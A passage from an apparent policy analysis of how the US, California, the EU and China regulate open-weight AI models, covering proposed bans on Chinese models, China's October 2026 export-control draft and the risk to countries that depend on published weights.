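In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, were still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on who has to obey:

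| Who would have to stop | How easily the government could enforce it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Easily, through purchasing rules | Protects official data; leaves private use alone |
| Cloud companies that host the models | Fairly easily, because there are few large ones | Most smaller businesses lose access to the largest models |
| All American businesses | With difficulty, because models run privately and under new names | Law-abiding firms pay more or use weaker models |
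| Anyone who downloads the weights | Hardly at all | Little effect on criminals or people abroad |

Officials would also have to decide which modified versions of Chinese models, if any, a ban should cover. Perplexity has published its own version of DeepSeek R1, and many companies have adapted Qwen for their products. Banning every modified version would affect a large share of American products built on open weights, but if the ban covered only the originals, a company could avoid it with a little fine-tuning.

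The risks in CNAS's summary also call for different measures. Weak refusals could help attackers, whom a ban that applies to American businesses would hardly affect. Political bias is a risk to ordinary users, and a business can test for it or retrain the model. Chip smuggling is a matter for customs and criminal law. A ban on hosting might reduce the income and influence that Chinese developers gain from American customers.

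### State law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers must publish a report describing such a model before releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

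The Californian law has no exemption for open weights, since it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, but it doesn't prohibit publishing them. By the formula above, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold, so a very capable open model may fall outside the law.

### China encourages open release and wants control over it

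In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open-source AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster thinks observers who took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights read too much into it. Xi also called for security and "controllability", and Chinese regulations give equal weight to development and security without settling which takes priority when they conflict. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, which could not have been written with today's models in mind.

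Earlier that month the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to a CNAS summary of Reuters reporting. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models.

Webster reasons that the Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must have considered their risks acceptable. He doubts the common prediction that it will intervene once open models help dissidents, because China already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people, and the strongest models need very expensive hardware. He finds it more plausible that a threat of cyberattacks on China would lead to restrictions. His reasoning is based partly on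 conversations with experts rather than official explanations, but the rules that followed two months later fit it well.

### The October 2026 export rules

On 16 October China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48") invited comments until 15 November. It also requires companies, with immediate effect and until the revised list comes into force, to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must report the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the expected price. The proposed controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so GLM-5.3's weights should be unaffected.

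The proposal has two levels. Companies could not export prohibited technologies, which include the AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code. They would need a licence for restricted ones, such as AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the main targets in its title. The ministry's spokesperson explained how the licences would work in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry explains the revised export list"):

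| How a restricted AI technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company offers an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| A Chinese company publishes it as open source | Automatic licence, in most cases as soon as the company applies |
| A Chinese company runs it on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| It runs locally on other computers abroad | Licence required, except for lightweight versions on users' own devices |

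For now, a Chinese developer can still publish weights with little delay. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The licence that developers need is automatic, but the government could make it harder to get. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still allowing these releases while making clear that it can stop them.

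The two cyber technologies could cause problems sooner. A general coding model such as GLM-5.3 can find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Its developer can expect an automatic licence if officials treat the model as an example of the restricted technology, but may be unable to publish it if they treat it as a generator of malicious code.

### What dependent countries could lose

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. Many governments have relied on that support. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, of which 50 are language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 17 start from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40 depend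 at least partly on weights that someone else published.

These countries would keep the models they already have, but might lose access to their successors. By Raschka's December figures, switching from the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, would have set them back about 84 days of progress. That is a modest loss, but the estimate assumes that American companies keep publishing open models, and it leaves out the work of adapting to a new model.

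Another Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain bargaining power over its own network. A country can copy weights more easily than it can replace a telephone network, so the comparison fits the model itself less well than the chips, cloud services and technical support around it. The October draft could increase dependence on China because it controls local installation but not access to Chinese-run services. With a local installation, a country could keep using a model without China's continuing consent.

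### What triggers a duty?

The rules differ most in what brings them into effect:

| Trigger | Where it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | EU exemption from some paperwork; automatic licences in China's draft | Treats release more leniently although nobody can reverse it |
| Computing power | EU systemic-risk duties; California's law, with a revenue test for some duties | Misses capable models that took less computing to train |
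| Ability | The June order to Anthropic; parts of China's draft | Tests may come late or underestimate the model |
| Country of origin | Proposed American bans | Says little about how dangerous a model is |

A single model could fall under several of these rules. If Z.ai trained a successor to GLM-5.3 with more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU would require it to assess the model's risks, even if it released the model under an MIT licence. In China, Z.ai would probably have to register the release, and later obtain a licence if the model counted as restricted technology. No US federal rule would require Z.ai to test the model before release, but its American customers might have to stop using the model if Congress or the president banned Chinese models.

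Rules triggered by a model's abilities track the danger most closely, but they work only if someone measures those abilities before the weights are released. Computing power could be a simple way to decide which models need testing, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use months before release, which leaves time for the tests.
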